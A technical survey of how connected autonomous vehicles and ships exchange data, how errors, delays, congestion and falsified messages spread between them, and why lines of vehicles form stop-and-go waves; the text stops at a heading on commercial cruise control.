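# Emergent behaviour and safety analysis of autonomous vehicles and vessels that communicate

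## How autonomous vehicles and vessels exchange information

Autonomous vehicles and vessels are cars, trucks and ships that can travel for at least part of a journey without a human at the controls. On land, an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, drives the vehicle. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for a ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. Many of these vehicles and vessels exchange data by radio. Engineers write V2V for messages between vehicles, and V2X for messages between a vehicle and anything else, such as a traffic signal.

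Radio can supply information that a vehicle's own sensors miss. A camera cannot see through a lorry, and no sensor can measure which exit another car will take. But exchanging information also makes the machines' behaviour interdependent. When ten cars respond to one car's braking or error, the group can behave in ways that no manufacturer designed and that a test of a single car would not reveal. This emergent behaviour can also arise without radio, because vehicles also respond to movements they detect with their sensors.

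### Messages between road vehicles

The simplest message is a status report. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines the European version, the Cooperative Awareness Message, which gives the time and the sender's position, motion, dimensions and vehicle type. American vehicles have a close equivalent, the Basic Safety Message. In its current specification, ETSI (2026) allows between one and ten Cooperative Awareness Messages a second. A car generates a new one when, since the last message, its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 metres or its speed by more than 0.5 metres per second. Otherwise, it generates one after at most a second.

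The message rate therefore depends on how the car is moving. A car at a steady 25 metres per second (90 km/h) covers 4 metres in 0.16 seconds, so it sends five or six messages a second. A parked car with its system running sends one a second. A car that brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared sends the maximum of ten, unless the radio channel is congested, in which case it may have to space its messages up to a second apart. Each message goes only to receivers in direct range, which must not forward it. The sender signs each message with a digital certificate that lists what the sender may transmit, so an ordinary car cannot validly request right of way as an ambulance. Messages can also include a predicted path and the position of the pedals.

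Status reports cover only vehicles that have a radio, so a car or a roadside unit can also broadcast what its own sensors detect, which engineers call collective or cooperative perception. In the format that ETSI (2023) published, the sender lists the objects it perceives, such as pedestrians, animals and cars without radios, with at least a position and a detection time for each. It can also describe stretches of road where it has found nothing, and the type and field of view of its sensors. The sensor details help the receiver tell whether an empty list came from a car with a clear view or from one whose view was blocked. A receiver can merge several reports of the same pedestrian into a more certain estimate if they come from independent sensors, and it may notice a false report because it differs from the true ones.

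Manoeuvre messages are newer and carry a vehicle's plan. ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) sets out how they could work. Each vehicle periodically broadcasts a reference trajectory, the path and timing it currently plans to drive. It may add a requested trajectory, which it would prefer but cannot take because a vehicle with priority occupies the space. The other vehicle can explicitly accept or refuse, or it can simply change its own reference trajectory, which the requester treats as consent. Vehicles can also attach a cost to each trajectory, on a scale from −1 (the best path possible with everyone's help) to +1 (the greatest effort a vehicle will make for another). Manufacturers calculate this cost in their own ways, so two cars will give different numbers to the same manoeuvre, and ETSI treats the figure only as an indication of a trend.

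All these messages can travel over either of two short-range radio systems: ITS-G5, which is derived from Wi-Fi, and PC5, the direct link in the cellular standards. A car with only one of these systems cannot receive messages directly from a car with only the other, even if both use the same message formats. Messages can also take a longer route over ordinary mobile networks and through a server.

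### Messages between ships

Ships have broadcast status messages for much longer than road vehicles, using the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS sends a ship's identity, position, course, speed and heading over two VHF radio channels. IMO rules require it on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages and on passenger ships of any size. A large ship reports every 2 to 10 seconds under way, with shorter intervals when it is moving fast or turning, and every three minutes at anchor. To share the channels without a central controller, each transmitter reserves short time slots and announces which one it will use next.

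A ship at 20 knots moves about 60 metres in the six seconds between AIS reports, so AIS gives a far coarser picture of nearby traffic than cars get. This is usually good enough, because ships need minutes rather than seconds to get out of each other's way. The weakness of AIS is that its messages have little room for a ship's plans, and crews type the destination and similar voyage details by hand, which leads to predictable mistakes.

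The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), the successor to AIS, keeps AIS and adds channels with a much higher data rate, two-way messages and a satellite link. This allows route exchange, in which a ship sends its upcoming waypoints and planned times to other ships or to a shore centre. The European project Sea Traffic Management tried this on merchant ships in the late 2010s. A shore centre could review a ship's route and suggest a change, which the ship's officers could decline. On an autonomous ship, software would receive these messages, and it can use a list of waypoints far more easily than a conversation over voice radio.

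### Four classes of cooperation, and one merge

SAE International's taxonomy J3216 sorts road messages by how much cooperation they involve. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, lists the classes in order, as given in the 2021 edition: Class A (status sharing), B (intent sharing), C (agreement seeking) and D (prescriptive).

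A motorway merge shows what each class adds. Suppose a car on the slip road and a car on the motorway are both travelling at 25 metres per second, and each is 100 metres from the point where their lanes join. Both will get there in four seconds, and the motorway car has priority.

With Class A messages, the cars exchange their positions and speeds, and possibly what their sensors detect. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) paraphrases such a message as "Here I am, and here is what I see." The motorway car's software can calculate that the two paths will meet, but it has to estimate whether the other car will speed up and go in front or slow down and go behind.

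Class B removes some of that guesswork because the slip-road car now broadcasts its plan to enter in front at four seconds. The motorway car may make room, but FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) states that receivers need not act on a shared plan and that every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do. The plan also depends on the sender's estimate of its own position, so if that estimate is off by a lane, the plan will be too.

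In Class C, the slip-road car can propose a plan for the *other* car. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) uses this ability to distinguish agreement from intent. The slip-road car sends its requested trajectory. The motorway car's software checks the request against its own trajectory, finds the conflict and looks for an alternative. To arrive a second later, the motorway car would have to cover its 100 metres in five seconds, at an average of 20 metres per second instead of 25. If this slowdown is acceptable, it adopts the slower trajectory and sends an acceptance. If not, it sends a refusal, and the slip-road car must slow down and look for another gap.

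A conflict can persist even when both cars are working correctly. ETSI gives the example of a car entering a motorway whose software accepts a margin of less than a second before a collision, while a car already on the motorway needs more than a second. The entering car's software detects no conflict, but the other car's does. The proposed remedy is a fallback, typically slowing down, that applies to every vehicle regardless of priority. This rule is sensible for one car, but two cars that follow it may both slow down, and then neither has cleared the way for the other.

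Class D replaces the request with an instruction. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes the same merge directed by roadside equipment and supported by Class A or Class C messages between the cars. In ETSI's study, by contrast, a roadside unit that helps with an ordinary merge only makes a suggestion, and the motorway car may keep its right of way. ETSI reserves prescriptive messages for senders such as police, rescue services and road operators that have special permission from an authority. Even then, the receiving vehicle stays responsible for its own manoeuvre and may decline for good reason, though it might have to record that reason for later inspection. On this evidence, the two bodies have not yet agreed on how much a car should obey an outside instruction.

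SAE states explicitly that J3216 does not make cooperation a condition of safe automated driving. A car must be able to handle a merge even when it receives no radio messages.

### Direct messages, the operator's cloud, and observation

Radio between vehicles is only one of the ways autonomous systems affect each other, and it is probably the least important one for today's robotaxis.

Nearby vehicles can send messages directly to each other, including vehicles from different manufacturers, provided that their radios and message formats match. The messages arrive within a fraction of a second, but the signal weakens with distance.

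An operator's cloud links vehicles that belong to the same company. Each car reports to a server, which sends maps, routes, instructions or new software to the whole fleet. Two cars at opposite ends of a city can then change their behaviour together without ever having been in radio range of each other. ETSI notes that such central systems have no sensors of their own at the scene and depend entirely on what vehicles and roadside equipment upload. Only the cars themselves can check locally for errors in the uploads or the server.

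Autonomous vehicles and vessels can observe others nearby, even those that have not agreed to share data and carry no communication equipment. A car's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) track the vehicles around it, and its software predicts where they will go. These predictions are uncertain because the car cannot observe another car's chosen route or braking limits. As ETSI notes, cautious road users therefore drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps. Robotaxis can end up in a standoff if each waits for the other to reveal its plan.

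Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, says its cars share the road changes they detect with the rest of the fleet through the cloud. It also says remote staff respond to a car's requests for help with a confusing scene while the car's own system continues driving. Its accounts describe detecting other road users with cameras, lidar and radar, not V2V radio. Baidu, which runs robotaxis in China, has gone further towards V2X and has demonstrated driving with the help of roadside sensors. Neither company's public accounts describe a direct link to a rival's cars. Private arrangements could exist, but it is reasonable to assume that when cars from two fleets meet at a junction, the only information they have about each other comes from their sensors.

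Safety analysis is harder because cars in one fleet are connected and nearly identical, so an error can reach all of them at once. Cars from different fleets also differ from each other and have no connection they could use to clear up misunderstandings.

### Deployment in late 2026

On roads, production cars already use status messages, but most other message types are still in development. *Cooperative Awareness Messages* (Bauder et al., 2023) notes that the cooperative vehicles Volkswagen sells in Europe use two ETSI services, one of which is the status message. Manoeuvre messages are being standardised and tested. SAE published a first protocol for them, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, in 2023. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) tested them on real vehicles at junctions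 without signals and included pedestrians' and cyclists' trajectories in the exchange. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) demonstrated a car on a motorway autopilot slowing to let another in after receiving its message, but described the ETSI standard as ongoing. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities without waiting for these developments. Governments may speed up adoption by making V2V equipment compulsory, as India has proposed.

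Traffic will stay mixed for a long time. ETSI expects cars with very different radios and degrees of automation to share the road. A car without a radio can drive into a gap that two connected cars have just arranged.

Nearly every large merchant ship already broadcasts its status, but the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) is at an early stage and few ships are autonomous. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has drawn up a code for autonomous ships, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code.

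### What counts as emergent behaviour

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. People often use "emergent" more loosely, for anything surprising that a complicated system does. For vehicles, the stricter definition implies two checks. The behaviour should disappear if the vehicles stop interacting but are otherwise unchanged. It should also be impossible to find by studying one vehicle alone, including its specification and test results.

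A traffic jam with no obstacle is an example of emergent behaviour. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes slightly more, and some way back the traffic stops. If the same cars are far enough apart that none reacts to another, the jam never forms. Testing one car by itself would reveal at most a small over-reaction to the car in front, not a jam.

A brake failure in one car is not emergent behaviour, because the brakes would also fail on an empty road and an inspection of that car would find the cause. The failure may well trigger emergent behaviour if the cars behind respond in a way that makes matters worse, but only their response is emergent.

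A planned platoon is a line of trucks that follow each other closely under automatic control. The formation is collective, because it breaks up without the radio link, but it is also designed, because each truck's controller contains an instruction to hold a set gap behind the truck ahead. The gap setting alone does not show whether a small braking error grows as it passes down a line of ten such trucks.

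Darius and colleagues sort emergence into four types, following an earlier scheme by Jochen Fromm. In type I, such as a mechanical clock, the parts produce an effect but the whole does not influence the parts in return. In type II, the whole does influence the parts. The result is stable if reinforcing and dampening influences balance (type IIa) and unstable if only one kind is present (type IIb), as in a nuclear chain reaction. Type III has many feedback loops at once, some of which may reinforce in the short run and dampen in the long run, and includes systems that adapt when their surroundings change. Type IV, which they leave aside, covers the appearance of wholly new systems, such as life or culture.

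The phantom jam is type IIb while it grows, because dense traffic makes each car brake and braking makes the traffic denser. It resembles a wave on water, which is classed as type I, but differs in that cars run controllers that respond to the surrounding traffic, while water molecules are passive. A line of cars that absorbs disturbances would be type IIa, and competing fleets that learn from each other's driving would be type III.

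Type I emergence includes both a machine's intended function and its technical faults, so on a literal reading both the platoon and the failed brake would be emergent. This fits poorly with the paper's definition of emergence, since a broken part can explain a stopped clock without reference to interaction. The paper also describes feedback as a necessary condition for emergence, and type I has no feedback from the whole. For safety work, it seems better to keep the definition and drop type I, because ordinary component testing already covers faults and the paper identifies type IIb as a potential source of systemic risk.

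They also count both messages and observation as direct interaction, and reserve "indirect" for effects that pass through the environment. For vehicles, it helps to treat messages and observation separately, because a radio failure stops the messages but vehicles can still observe each other.

Messaging can show emergent behaviour. Lyamin, Vinel and Jonsson (2014), in *On the performance of ETSI EN 302 637-2 CAM generation frequency management*, examined a draft of the trigger rules for status messages and found that their performance might deteriorate over time in a group of nearby vehicles that move alike. This could happen because cars at the same speed take the same time to cover 4 metres, a distance that triggers a new message. Two cars that happen to transmit at the same instant will therefore tend to do so again, and their signals can interfere each time. ETSI's current rules have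 every car start its checks at a random moment, which makes simultaneous transmission less likely at the outset but does not by itself stop it once it has begun. Testing one car alone would not reveal the problem, because each radio would be following its rules correctly.

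## Errors, delays and false messages that spread between vehicles

A message can arrive intact and still mislead the car that receives it. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road from behind a parked lorry. Car A can see her, but the lorry blocks the view of car B, which is coming the other way. A broadcasts its detection, and B's software has to decide whether to brake. That decision depends on A's sensor, both cars' estimates of their own positions, both clocks, the radio channel, and the fusion software that combines A's report with what B's own sensors detect. Any of these can introduce an error.

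### From one car's sensor to another car's brakes

Suppose car A detects a pedestrian with lidar and sends the pedestrian's position to car B. The lidar measures where the pedestrian is relative to A. A's software converts this to a map position using A's own position and heading, so an error in either also shifts the pedestrian's map position. A heading error of one degree shifts a person 50 metres away by 0.9 metres. B then calculates where that point is relative to itself, which adds B's position error. If each car is typically wrong about its own position by 1 metre, and the two errors are independent, the combined error is typically √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 metres, which is enough to make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane.

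Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, measured how position errors affect the picture of the road that connected cars share. They simulated a roundabout with six connected cars, divided the ground into cells and calculated the probability that each cell was occupied. One car could observe 24% of the area, and six together could observe 86%. With perfect positions, sharing also raised the proportion of occupied cells that the software found, from 82% to 94%. However, of the cells that the software marked as occupied, 6% were actually empty when one car worked alone and 12.5% when six cooperated. With position errors of 2 metres, these figures rose to 26% and 30%, while six cars found 81% of the occupied cells and one car found 72%. The researchers consider the additional correct detections worth the additional false ones. For general awareness they probably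 are, but a false object directly ahead can make a car brake unnecessarily. The researchers did not model a radio network, so message delay and loss would add to these errors.

A lidar typically takes about 0.1 seconds to complete a scan. According to *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026), cars send lists of the objects they detect every 0.1 to 1 second. If the pedestrian appears just after a scan, and her detection just misses a message, 0.2 seconds can pass before A transmits anything about her, even at the fastest rate. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 6 metres in that time. At the slowest rate, the delay can reach 1.1 seconds, during which the car covers 33 metres.

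The receiver can partly correct for a known delay by assuming that the object kept moving at its last reported speed. If the object is a car that has begun to brake at 8 metres per second squared, the estimated position is wrong by only 4 centimetres after 0.1 seconds, but by 4 metres after a second. Clock errors are harder to correct because the receiver does not know about them. If A's clock is wrong by 0.1 seconds, B will place a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second 3 metres from its true position.

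Lost messages tend to come in bursts. *ECPR* (2015), a proposal for controlling message rates and transmission power, cites measurements in which buildings and vehicles blocked the signal and receivers lost several messages in a row. If each message had an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing a given five in a row would be only one in 100,000. At ten messages a second, a burst of five leaves a gap of half a second, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 15 metres. A lorry that hides a pedestrian from one vehicle may also weaken the signal from another. Lost messages also disturb platoons and can leave negotiations between cars unfinished.

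Finally, B's software must determine which reports refer to the same object. With errors of 1.4 metres, it may record two pedestrians walking a metre apart as one, or one pedestrian as two.

### Counting the same evidence several times

When several sensors measure the same position with independent errors, the fusion software adds the inverses of their variances (a variance is the square of the typical error) to get the inverse variance of the combined estimate. Four such measurements, each with a typical error of 1 metre, give 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the combined variance is 0.25 square metres and the typical error is 0.5 metres.

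Now suppose that only A can see a stopped vehicle, and that its estimate of the vehicle's position has an error of 1 metre. Cars B, C and D receive this estimate, add it to their own pictures of the road and broadcast the result. A combines their three reports with its own estimate as if all four were independent, and its software calculates an error of 0.5 metres. All four came from a single measurement, so the true error is still 1 metre. If the cars repeat the exchange, the calculated error falls to 0.25 metres and then keeps halving.

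This false confidence makes A give too little weight to new evidence. When its sensor takes a new measurement with an error of 1 metre, the software should give the old estimate and the new measurement equal weight. Because it treats the old estimate as accurate to 0.5 metres, it gives the new measurement a weight of only one fifth.

Double counting can also make a car too certain that an object exists. Suppose a sensor is right 80% of the time and a patch of road is equally likely to be occupied or empty. One report of an object raises the probability that the patch is occupied to 80%. If the software treats four copies of that report as independent, the probability rises to 0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), or 99.6%. Antonopoulos and colleagues use this kind of rule, which assumes that reports are independent. The cars in their system share only what their own sensors detect, so they don't repeat each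 other's reports. But four cars with identical software might all mistake the same reflection for a pedestrian, and their reports would not be independent either.

Cars can avoid echoes by never passing on received detections, but this works only if every manufacturer keeps to it. Covariance intersection is a method of fusion that does not require the software to know where the estimates came from. For two estimates with error covariances P₁ and P₂ (in one dimension, simply their variances), the combined covariance P follows from

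P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes P smallest. The software weights the two positions in the same way. Because the weights add up to one, copies cannot create new confidence. Four copies of A's estimate, each with a weight of a quarter, give a claimed error of 1 metre, which is correct.

However, covariance intersection gives no extra confidence when independent estimates agree. Combining four independent sensor readings, each with an error of 1 metre, still gives a stated error of 1 metre, when 0.5 would be justified. The method helps more when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one car locates an object to within 0.5 metres along the road and 2 metres across it, and another car does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 0.7 metres in both directions, against 0.5 metres for ordinary fusion of independent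 estimates. A car that uses the method will therefore often leave wider margins than it needs. The method also depends on each sender reporting its error accurately, so it does not protect against a faulty sensor or a deliberately false message.

### How a shared radio channel couples the cars

Cars within range of each other share a radio channel, so each car's messages leave less capacity for the others. Amador, Soto and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of the ETSI DCC Adaptive Approach and Related Algorithms*, give a typical status message as nearly 400 bytes and the channel's capacity as 6 megabits per second. At ten messages a second, each car uses about 32 kilobits per second, so about 190 cars would fill the channel. A congested motorway can have that many within radio range. As traffic gets denser, each car must therefore send messages less often, so its neighbours have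 older information.

Each car measures what fraction of the time the channel is busy and adjusts its own sending rate, without a central controller. Under ETSI's original, reactive rule, the car moves between a few fixed states as the load crosses set thresholds. In the version that Amador and colleagues describe, a car may send up to 20 messages a second when the channel is less than 30% busy, between 10 and 2 in the intermediate states, and one in the most restrictive state.

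A simplified rule shows why the message rate can oscillate. Suppose that cars send ten messages a second when the channel is less than 40% busy, and five otherwise. With 100 cars at ten messages a second, the channel is 53% busy. Every car measures this and drops to five, which lowers the load to 27%. Every car then measures a load below 40% and goes back to ten.

Marzouk, Zagrouba and colleagues (2015) simulated 600 vehicles in an area 1.3 kilometres square in *An empirical study of Unfairness and Oscillation in ETSI DCC*. Under an older version of ETSI's rules, one car relaxed its limit while a neighbouring car tightened its own, because they had measured the channel at different moments. A newer version removed this unfairness, but the channel load still fluctuated considerably. One possible reason is that cars on a motorway slow down together, which changes when they send status messages.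 The fluctuations were smaller in city traffic, where cars move less alike, but the researchers could not confirm the cause. The simulator's coarse sampling of the channel may also have contributed.

LIMERIC, an adaptive method, replaces the fixed states with small continuous corrections. At each step n, a car updates δ, the share of transmission time it allows itself:

δ(n) = (1 − α)δ(n − 1) + β(target load − measured load).

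The original settings were α = 0.1, β = 0.0067 and a target load of 60%. If 100 cars are within radio range of each other, the load settles at about 52%, which allows each car roughly ten 400-byte messages a second. With 200 cars, it settles at 56% and each car gets about five. The method is also fair, because two cars that measure the same load make the same correction, and the difference between their shares shrinks by 10% at every step.

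LIMERIC can oscillate too. Summing the equation over K cars shows that each step multiplies the total load's distance from its resting value by 1 − α − Kβ. For 100 cars this factor is 0.23, so the load settles quickly. For 250 cars it is about −0.78, so the load swings above and below its resting value before settling. If the factor falls below −1, the swings grow. Amador and colleagues put this limit at 285 cars.

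In 2018 ETSI added an adaptive rule based on LIMERIC, with α = 0.016, β = 0.0012 and a cap on the size of each correction. By the same calculation, its limit is about 1,650 cars even without the cap. But the smaller settings make it slower. With an update every 0.2 seconds, a difference between two cars' shares takes almost nine seconds to halve. In simulations, Amador and colleagues found that the rule performed well in steady traffic, but that their own variant did better when conditions changed suddenly, as when a car turns from a quiet street into a busy one. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the ETSI Adaptive DCC Algorithm* (2024) notes that the specification keeps the older, reactive rule alongside the adaptive one. Cars on the same road could therefore be following different rules.

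Cooperative perception makes radio congestion worse because its messages grow with the number of objects in view. Todisco and colleagues simulated a motorway with 150 connected cars per kilometre, using object counts from real sensor recordings. Each object adds 13 bytes to a message. Once a second, a car also attaches its full security certificate, which takes 231 bytes, as much as 17 objects. When every car sent all its detections every 0.1 seconds, nearby cars received the most useful information, but reception fell fastest with distance. A better compromise was to send every 0.2 seconds, cap the message at 400 bytes and include only the most valuable objects. An early 2026 draft revision of ETSI's rules takes a similar approach.

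This solution depends on how the software values objects. In the simulation, an object's value fell with its distance from the sender and reached zero at 50 metres. A pedestrian 60 metres from the sender would be assigned a value of zero, even if she were directly in front of the receiver. The researchers acknowledge that the measure needs to reflect what matters to the receiving car.

### False data and the checks against it

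The signature on a message shows which certificate holder sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents are true. A car with a valid certificate can send false data because someone has tampered with the car or because a sensor is misaligned.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, made the first broad study of what a dishonest participant could do. They simulated 300 scenes in which a dishonest car tried to make another car perceive a vehicle that did not exist, and 300 in which it tried to make the other car miss a real one. Each scene had three to five connected cars, including the dishonest one. Where cars shared raw sensor data or partly processed data, the attack succeeded in 86% to 99% of scenes. Where they shared only finished lists of objects, the dishonest car could almost always invent a vehicle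 but almost never hide one, because any honest car that saw the vehicle would still report it. The researchers also replayed recordings from three real cars through Baidu's driving software. In one case the software stopped for a vehicle that was not there, and in another it reported a collision with a vehicle it had failed to perceive.

The paper's defence has each car share a map of which ground it sees as free, occupied or unknown, and the receiver looks for contradictions between the maps. The abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5% with a false alarm rate of 3%, although the paper's results for the individual attacks in simulation range from 81% to 84%. Ordinary timing errors made attacks much harder to detect. When half of the lidar scans arrived 0.1 seconds late, the defence recognised 60% of non-existent objects, and only 35% if the software did not synchronise the scans first.

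Newer work shows that small falsehoods are much harder to catch. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied false data that misplaces a real vehicle by at most half a metre at a time. The receiving car's tracking software projects the false movement forward and may predict that the vehicle will enter the car's lane. In a simulation where the receiving car could react, it braked needlessly in 9 of 12 runs and lost about half its speed within a second on average. In 4 of 10 other runs, it braked dangerously late for a real obstacle. Older defences, including the 2023 map comparison, detected at most about 13% of such cases. A new check that examines the objects nearest to the car caught 58% to 84% in simulated data, but only about half in data from real roads. It also falsely flagged 5% of honest cases.

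A false alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when almost all messages are true. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is false, and that a check catches 80% of false messages while flagging 5% of true ones. Only about one alarm in 600 would concern a false message. A car that discarded data at every alarm would mostly be discarding good data.

Misbehaviour reporting can use such weak evidence more safely. A car forwards suspicious messages to an authority, which compares reports from many cars and can withdraw the suspected sender's certificates. This can remove a sender that keeps transmitting false messages or a car with a broken sensor, but it is too slow to help a car that must decide immediately whether to brake.

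*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that designers should treat consistency checks between vehicles as a core requirement. Such checks need at least two views of the same place. Antonopoulos and colleagues, for example, propose treating a car as less reliable if several others contradict it about ground they can all see. If only one car can see behind a lorry, no other vehicle can confirm or contradict its report.

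### Whether to act on a message that the car cannot confirm

The argument for acting on an unconfirmed message is that waiting for confirmation would defeat its purpose. Suppose vehicle B is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), needs half a second to react and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 21 metres to stop. If vehicle A warns B of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, B can stop with 9 metres to spare. If B waits until its own sensors detect the pedestrian at 12 metres, it will hit her at about 11 metres per second, or 40 km/h. Most messages will be honest, and a needless stop usually does far less harm than a fatal collision.

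However, B cannot tell a true warning from a false one, and a needless hard stop on a fast road endangers the cars behind. One false message can also reach every connected car in range and make many of them brake at once, whereas a single car's sensor error affects that car first. B can also take precautions without the message. Careful drivers slow down beside a parked lorry because someone might step out, and an automated driving system can do the same.

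Much of the disagreement concerns two situations that call for different rules. In the 2026 study, the small falsehoods were about vehicles that the receiving car could see. In that situation, the car's own sensors could take precedence, and no message should be able to erase something they detect. Zhang and colleagues consider such a rule, but note that nobody yet knows how to discard remote data reliably without also losing the reports of hidden objects that make sharing useful.

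For hidden objects, a car could respond to an unconfirmed message by driving more cautiously, but not by making an emergency stop. In the example, B might brake gently at 2 metres per second squared until its own sensors detect the pedestrian, and then brake hard. With 30 metres' warning it would still hit her, at about 24 km/h instead of 40. With 50 metres' warning it would stop in time. This compromise limits the harm from a false message, but it protects the pedestrian only if a true message arrives early, and delay and congestion make messages late. A second report could justify harder braking if it is independent and does not just repeat the first.

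## Speed disturbances in a line of connected vehicles

A phantom jam can form even when every sensor and every message is accurate. A line of cars is called string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. For a simple controller, a short calculation gives the exact boundary between stable and unstable lines.

### The condition for a simple controller

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the gap to the car ahead and works the accelerator and brake to keep it. A basic version follows the rule

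acceleration = k₁(gap − h × speed) + k₂(speed difference).

Here h is the time headway, so at 25 metres per second and a headway of 1 second the car aims for a gap of 25 metres. The speed difference is the speed of the car ahead minus the car's own. The constant k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. With k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.5, a gap that is 5 metres too short makes the car brake at 1 metre per second squared. Approaching the car ahead at 2 metres per second has the same effect.

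Now suppose that the speed of the car ahead, u, rises and falls in a regular wave, and call the follower's speed v. The gap changes at the rate u − v, so differentiating the rule once removes the gap from it:

v″ = k₁(u − v − hv′) + k₂(u′ − v′).

The follower's speed settles into a wave with the same period. If ω is the angular frequency of the wave (2π divided by its period), the ratio R of the follower's speed swing to the leader's is given by

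R² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁h + k₂)²ω²].

The wave does not grow if R is at most 1, which means that the denominator must be at least as large as the numerator. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by ω² leaves

ω² + k₁²h² + 2k₁k₂h − 2k₁ ≥ 0.

The first term is always positive, so fast waves satisfy this most easily and very slow waves, for which ω² is almost zero, are the hardest to damp. Dropping ω² and dividing by k₁ gives the condition that covers every wave:

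k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2.

Any small disturbance is a sum of such waves. If the condition holds, none of them grows, and if it fails, some do.

With k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.5 and a headway of 1 second, the left side is 1.2, so the line is unstable. Waves with a period longer than about 16 seconds grow, and shorter ones die out. The fastest-growing wave has a period of about 24 seconds and grows by 6% per vehicle. That is hard to notice in a test of two cars, but the wave is about 1.8 times its original size after ten followers and 5.7 times after thirty. By then, a speed change of 2 metres per second at the front has grown to about 11 metres per second.

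The smallest headway that satisfies the condition is about 1.53 seconds, but longer headways reduce road capacity. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second, a lane carries about 3,090 cars an hour at a headway of 1 second and about 2,120 at 1.53 seconds.

A designer could instead make the car react more strongly to speed differences. With k₂ = 0.9, the line is just stable at 1 second. This remedy becomes less attractive once the calculation includes delay. If the car's measurements of the gap and of the other car's speed arrive τ seconds late, the same steps give

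k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2 + 2τ(k₁h + k₂).

With the original settings, a delay of half a second raises the smallest stable headway from 1.53 to about 2.06 seconds. To keep a headway of 1 second with that delay, k₂ would have to be 2, and the car would then brake at 2 metres per second squared whenever it closed in on the car ahead at 1 metre per second. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and the car would also react to every small error in its speed measurements. Lag in the engine and brakes makes the stability condition even stricter.

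### Waves on a ring road

Human drivers produce the same waves. In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and other Japanese researchers published the first experimental demonstration that a jam can form without a bottleneck. According to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a short report in the mathematics magazine Plus, they put 22 cars on a single-lane circuit 230 metres long and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first. Then a wave formed and travelled backwards around the circuit, forcing some cars almost to stop while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch up. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* that the jam appeared after roughly ten minutes.

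On a ring, the last car is directly ahead of the first, so a disturbance that grows from car to car returns larger and goes round again. The circuit therefore represents a very long line. The cars were also close together, with about 10.5 metres of road each, including the car's own length. For a car 4.5 metres long, that leaves a headway of roughly 0.7 seconds.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring, and gave one car an automatic speed controller. In the first run, waves appeared after 79 seconds. The researchers then switched on the controller, which held a set speed unless the gap became too short. At a set speed of 7.5 metres per second, the standard deviation of speeds on the ring fell from 3.31 to 0.64 metres per second. Hard braking fell from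 8.6 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre, and fuel use fell by 42%. The waves began to return when the researchers raised the set speed to 8 metres per second, which was faster than the traffic could go. They also returned after the controller was switched off.

One car can have this effect because the growth from car to car multiplies. If twenty cars each enlarge a wave by 6%, together they enlarge it 3.2 times. If a twenty-first car passes on less than about 31% of the speed changes it encounters, the wave shrinks with each lap. To do this, the car must let the gap in front of it grow and shrink. If the speed of the traffic ahead swings 5 metres per second above and below the average once a minute, the gap in front of a car that holds the average speed varies by almost 100 metres. Other drivers will move into that space on a motorway, which they cannot do on a ring.

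The experiment gives weaker evidence that smoothing lets more cars through. In the first run, the flow rose from 1,827 to 2,085 cars an hour with the controller at its best setting, but it rose further, to 2,133, after the researchers switched the controller off. In the third run, where the car estimated the average speed by itself, the waves shrank but the flow fell by 2.5%. The researchers had also told the other drivers to concentrate on closing any gap that opened, so that they would not smooth out the waves themselves, and ordinary drivers may close gaps less eagerly.

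In the second run, a trained human drove the controlled car without automation, aiming for an average speed that an observer read out, and halved the spread of speeds. The benefit evidently comes from the style of driving, and a car with ordinary cruise control may not drive this way.

### Commercial cruise control

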